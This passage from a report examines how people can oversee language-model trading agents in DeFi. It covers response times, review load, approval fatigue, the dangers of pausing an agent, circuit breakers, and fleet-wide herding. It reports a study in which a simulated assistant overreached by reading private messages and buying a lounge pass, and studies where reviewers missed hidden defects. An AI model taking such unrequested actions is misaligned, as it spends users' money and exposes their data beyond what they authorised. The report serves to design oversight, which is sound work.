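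Changes in behaviour are quicker to measure than changes in profit. Barton and colleagues note that agents' choices can be clear within a day, while results take weeks. If a developer rewords a prompt to make an agent trade less, the next day's trade count can show whether it did, but it takes much longer to tell whether trading less was more profitable.

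## What people can oversee when the agent acts in seconds

A developer can fix a wrong setting only after someone notices it. By then the agent has usually traded, and it may trade again before anyone understands the problem. What people can oversee therefore depends on how quickly they respond and how many of the agent's decisions they can read.

### Five minutes in blocks

Suppose an agent makes a bad purchase and its software alerts the owner. The owner takes one minute to notice the alert, three to read the trace and one to tell the agent to stop, which is a good response time for someone who is also doing something else. In those five minutes, Ethereum produces 25 blocks. Base used to produce 150, when its blocks were two seconds apart, but now produces 1,500 because it switched to 200-millisecond blocks in November 2026.

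The bad purchase settled in one of the first blocks, so the owner can prevent only the agent's later actions. A compiled bot, which has its trading rules written into its code, can react to every block, while a language-model agent decides far less often.

| Agent | Time between decisions | Decisions during a five-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled bot on Base, before November 2026 | 2 seconds | Up to 150 |
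| Compiled bot on Base, since the switch | 0.2 seconds | Up to 1,500 |
| Compiled bot on Ethereum | 12 seconds | Up to 25 |
| DX Terminal Pro agent | 4 to 5 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| DXAP agent on the fastest schedule | 15 minutes | 0 or 1, plus any triggers it has set |

An owner who responds this fast can stop a language-model agent partway through a run of bad trades, but a compiled bot may have finished the run by then.

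People usually take far longer than a few seconds to contain a real emergency. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 52 emergency interventions, many of them responses to attacks on DeFi protocols. Where a fixed group of keyholders could act, the median time to contain the problem was about 30 minutes, or 150 Ethereum blocks. Councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and public votes took days or weeks. These times start at the first credible alert, so they exclude any period before someone noticed the problem. Some of the teams also had outside security companies watching for attacks, which few owners of a single agent can afford.

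### Bots that trade without a model

A compiled bot could in principle consult an AI model while it trades. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, tested for this by checking whether trading fell during AI service outages, as it should if live bots depended on those services.

Wu compiled a record of 5,868 outages at 30 providers and compared it with about five million MEV transactions on Ethereum. During outages, arbitrage continued at 0.99 times its usual rate (uncertainty interval 0.96 to 1.02), and at 1.00 times on Base. Sandwich attacks did not detectably decline either.

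On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of Ethereum addresses releasing a new trading contract fell by about a third (interval 8% to 51%). The same operators' total contract releases, most of them unrelated to trading, hardly changed. This is probably because developers use AI to write and test their trading bots, which then run without it. A model call takes several seconds, which is too slow for a competitive bot that has to submit its trade within milliseconds.

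Liquidations fit this pattern less well. During outages, they ran at 0.22 to 0.51 times their usual rate, depending on the comparison. Wu does not explain the shortfall. Liquidations come in bursts when prices fall, and in one comparison the count was already low before the outages began, so the bots may have had fewer positions to liquidate.

With most compiled bots, neither a person nor a model judges each trade, but a person can review the code and its limits before release and the results afterwards. A language-model agent, by contrast, can't decide anything while its model is unavailable, so it needs protective orders that work without the model whenever it has an open position.

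### How much one person can read

DX Terminal Pro made about 357,000 invocations a day, which led to about 14,300 on-chain actions. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 960 in an eight-hour day, or 6.7% of them. It would take 15 reviewers to check every action and more than 370 to check every invocation, including the decisions not to trade. Even 30 seconds is optimistic, because the record of one invocation is about 9,300 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words, and a reviewer would only have time to read a summary.

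Trading also comes in surges. In the busiest minute that Barton and colleagues report, agents made 441 purchases, which a person would need nearly four hours to read.

A reviewer who picks 960 of a day's actions at random has a 6.7% chance of seeing any particular bad trade. If the same fault causes ten bad trades that day, the chance of seeing at least one rises to about 50%. If it affects 1% of all actions, the sample should contain nine or ten examples. Random review is therefore a good way to find recurring faults, but it will probably miss a single disastrous trade. To find one, the reviewer should start with the largest trades.

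The owner of one agent can read every trade it makes. An average active vault had about four on-chain actions a day, which would take two minutes to read, and even the busiest setting would have taken about half an hour. Stopping a bad trade before it executes is harder, because the owner would have to be available day and night.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

People can approve each trade before it happens, watch the agent with the power to stop it, or review its trades afterwards.

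| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent | How it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each trade | Any trade the person recognises as bad | A bad trade that looks reasonable | Approving becomes a habit |
| Supervision with power to stop | Later trades in a bad run | The first trade | Attention drifts, or false alarms wear it down |
| Review afterwards | The same fault happening again | Losses already made | The reviewer trusts a tidy record |

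Requiring the owner's approval before a trade appears to offer the most protection, but the price can move while the agent waits. If ETH's daily volatility is 5%, its price typically moves about 0.3% in five minutes and 1% in an hour. If an agent proposes a purchase with a slippage tolerance of 0.5% and the owner approves it after five minutes, there is roughly a 5% chance that the price has already risen past the limit and the trade will fail. After an hour, the chance is about 31%. The software can request a new quote, but the owner approved the old price, not the new one. An hour is too long to wait for a sale meant to stop a loss, because the loss can grow in the meantime.

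Approval also depends on people refusing bad proposals. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

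The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the overreaching ones. That figure includes a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of them allowed and many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they still allowed 32%.

A second group began by writing rules for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they set 114 of the 140 to "ask". This group saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group. All the groups reported feeling highly in control.

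The participants had no money at risk, so they may have been less careful than an owner with $100,000 in a vault. Some may also have let the extra actions through because they liked them, not because they were deferring to the software. But they had only 18 decisions to make in about 11 minutes, with little to read, and they still let through a large share of what they hadn't asked for. An owner who answers "ask me" to every question about limits is postponing the decision, and will probably say yes when the agent asks.

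Developers who review traces may have a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The number of defects they found varied widely from task to task, while their confidence stayed the same. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a trading agent works.

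*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two causes of poor review. Automation bias leads people to trust the software's output and stop forming their own view, while decision fatigue leads them to approve automatically after many requests. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skill to judge the work.

The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often approval works, but they do suggest that a trading request should state the trade's effect. An owner can judge "Spend 30,000 USDC on about 9.87 ETH, which raises ETH from 10%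 to 40% of your account" more easily than "Call the swap function on this contract".

### When stopping makes things worse

Supervision is useful only if stopping the agent is safe. For example, the agent that puts up $300 to hold one ETH at $3,000 faces liquidation if the price falls to about $2,734. If its owner only pauses it, the position stays open and unmanaged. With daily volatility of 5%, the price has roughly a 7% chance of reaching the liquidation level within a day and nearly a 30% chance within three days.

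A pause may also cancel protection already in place. *Axient* (2026), a design for leveraged markets on the outcomes of events, distinguishes orders that survive a pause from those that it cancels. Its rules forbid counting on an order to reduce a position after a pause if the pause would cancel that order. An owner should find out in advance whether a pause would cancel the agent's stop orders. *Axient* also points out that pausing one module isn't enough if another still accepts new risk. Similarly, pausing an agent's spot trading doesn't pause its trading in perpetuals.

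The owner has several kinds of stop to choose from:

| Action | What it does well | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pause everything | Prevents all further trades | The agent can't exit, and open positions can still lose |
| Pause purchases only | Blocks new risk and leaves exits open | The agent may sell at bad prices |
| Close every position | Ends exposure to the market | Sales in a crash get poor prices or fail |
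| Automatic circuit breaker | Acts within a block at any hour | It can trigger falsely, or miss an event its rule doesn't cover |

For an agent that only holds tokens, pausing purchases is usually the best first step. An agent with leverage also has to cut its positions, ideally in stages.

Stopping the agent may also require a transaction, and the chain is most crowded when prices are crashing. On Ethereum, the base fee can rise by up to 12.5% per block while blocks are full. Over a five-minute response, or 25 blocks, it can rise 19-fold, so a pause order with last week's fee limit may not go through. Stopping the agent's server first is quicker because it needs no transaction. The owner can then withdraw the agent's permission on the chain. The owner should keep some spare ETH in the wallet that sends the order.

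The stop can also be unavailable. When an attacker exploited the exchange Balancer in November 2025, some of its older pools had passed a fixed date after which nobody could pause them. In a newer version the pause still worked, and the team contained the loss, according to Elem and Talmon. The expiry dates existed because a permanent power to freeze other people's money is itself a danger. Owners face less of this conflict over their own vaults, and can give a trusted person a key that can pause purchases but can't trade or withdraw.

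A hurried fix can add to the damage, as it did at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, in 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers by 1 August. The eighth ran an obsolete function that kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. Its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

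When ETH crashed on 12 March 2020, MakerDAO, a DeFi lending system, had to auction its borrowers' collateral and relied on independent bots to bid against each other. Fees on Ethereum soared, many bots couldn't get their bids into a block in time, and others won ETH with bids of zero. By the Maker Foundation's account, the auctions left the system with millions of dollars of debt not backed by collateral. MakerDAO's voters then lengthened the bidding period from ten minutes to six hours. An agent's emergency plan has a similar weakness if it depends on someone else's software being able to act in a crash.

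### Automatic circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading when a measurement crosses a set level, without waiting for a person. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) explains that US stock markets halt when an index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day, and says that equivalents in DeFi are rare.

A developer can't simply copy those levels. If a stock index typically moves 1% a day, a 7% fall is extraordinary. If ETH has a daily volatility of 5%, it would fall by at least 7% on about one day in twelve. A breaker that trips that often would interrupt ordinary trading, and the owner would soon want to switch it off.

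A stock market halt also applies to everyone, so nobody can trade while others wait. If one DeFi agent halts, the pool keeps trading and other people can sell before it does. This is another reason to have the circuit breaker block purchases but allow sales.

Elem and Talmon's data give some support to narrow stops, which target particular accounts or features. These contained attacks about as often as freezes of a whole protocol or network and were slightly faster at the median, but the sample is small, and teams may have used narrow stops for problems that were easier to isolate. Speed didn't guarantee success either, as keyholders were the fastest group but contained 38% of the problems, compared with 54% for councils.

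### Agents that trade together

The limits and stops on each vault can all work as intended while the agents as a group cause a crash. In DX Terminal Pro, agents rushed to buy FEET, and 1,544 of 3,454 active vaults bought it within an hour. They also rushed to sell POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between 438 sales. A person who took five minutes to respond would typically have missed about 30 of those sales.

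Suppose 438 agents each sell one ETH, one after another, into the pool with 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC. Ignoring fees and other traders, the first receives 2,997 USDC and the last 1,452. Each agent sells within about 0.1% of the price just before its trade, so every sale passes a 1% slippage check. Later agents receive less because earlier sales have already lowered the price, and a check on a single trade can't prevent that.

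*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* counts 3,878 sell cascades in 21 days, each with at least ten vaults selling the same token within ten minutes. That threshold is fairly low. If half of the on-chain actions were sales, spread evenly over 12 tokens, about four vaults would sell each token in an ordinary ten minutes, so some of the cascades were probably just busy periods for popular tokens.

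DXRG also reports that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token. It takes this as evidence that the agents behaved differently from one another despite the herding. But a period with 400 sales and one purchase would count, so the figure doesn't rule out severe crowding.

The agents shared a model and a prompt template, and they read the same market data. Each purchase of FEET raised the volume and momentum that the next agents saw, so one wave of buying could set off another without any communication between agents. DXRG doesn't isolate a cause. Shared data alone may be enough to produce some crowding, since *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes a similar pattern in high-speed trading programs. Most of these programs react alike to the same public information, and their trades are more correlated than people's.

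Mixing models might reduce the problem, but perhaps not by much. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models had similar biases in DXRG's test of token names. A better test would give one group of agents different models and the same data, and another group the same model but data at staggered times.

The developer can stagger the agents' schedules and limit how much of a token the whole fleet sells in ten minutes. Owners can't provide this protection themselves, because each sees only one ordinary-looking trade. The limit helps only if other buyers arrive during the delay, and owners at the back of the queue may get less than they would have without it. Owners should know about such a rule before they deposit money.

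### What the law requires

The rules for conventional markets don't require a person to approve each automated order. In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to run risk controls before orders reach it. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of compliance controls for trading agents, lists further duties from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Rule 3110 requires firms to supervise their business. According to a 2024 notice, existing duties apply to generative AI, and an earlier notice suggests that someone other than its developers should test the code.

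In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that immediately cancels all their unexecuted orders. Their monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, though the person alerted may take longer to understand it.

Most of these duties fall on a broker or investment firm. An agent that signs its own transaction and sends it to Uniswap doesn't go through one, so nobody has a duty to check the order before it reaches the market. MiCA, the EU's law on crypto-assets, doesn't cover fully decentralised services with no intermediary. In *Where AI meets blockchain* (2026), Wu explains that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys. Responsibility is unresolved when the agent comes from an anonymous developer, runs on decentralised infrastructure and trades across borders.

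Other rules are hard to apply to software even when someone is clearly responsible. *TradeGauntlet* notes that for the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, one kind of manipulation depends on whether a trader intended to cancel an order before it could trade. The paper's simulated agents placed orders in suspicious patterns, but the patterns didn't establish intent. A developer who keeps full traces would at least have more evidence to offer.

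### Setting limits or approving exceptions

One view is that people should set the limits, audit the results and stay out of individual trades. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026) argues for this division of labour in the search for trading signals, with people defining the acceptable risks and the standard of evidence, and agents searching within them. Barton and colleagues similarly favour controls in the code that places orders over stronger wording in the prompt. The figures on time and review load support this view. A limit in code applies to every trade and doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert.

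Others argue that large or unusual trades should still wait for a person's approval, because nobody can write a limit for every mistake. Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Perplexity and Anthropic have warned that people who see too many requests start approving them without scrutiny. An approval rule could have caught Lobstar Wilde's accidental transfer of 52 million tokens.

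For an individual owner, the two views are compatible. If 2% of trades needed approval, the owner of an average DX Terminal Pro vault would get a request about every 12 days. The developer would have to review 286 a day for the whole fleet, which would take over 14 hours at three minutes each, so it makes more sense to send the requests to the owners.

Yan's experiment suggests that people may not answer carefully even when requests are rare. The design should therefore assume that the owner may be asleep or inattentive. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the software should drop the purchase. Sales that reduce risk should go ahead without waiting for a reply. The approval threshold should apply to the day's total, because otherwise an agent with a $1,000 threshold could make ten purchases of $900 without asking. Approval shouldn't override the hard limits, so that a careless "yes" can't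 lose more than the owner agreed to risk when there was time to think.
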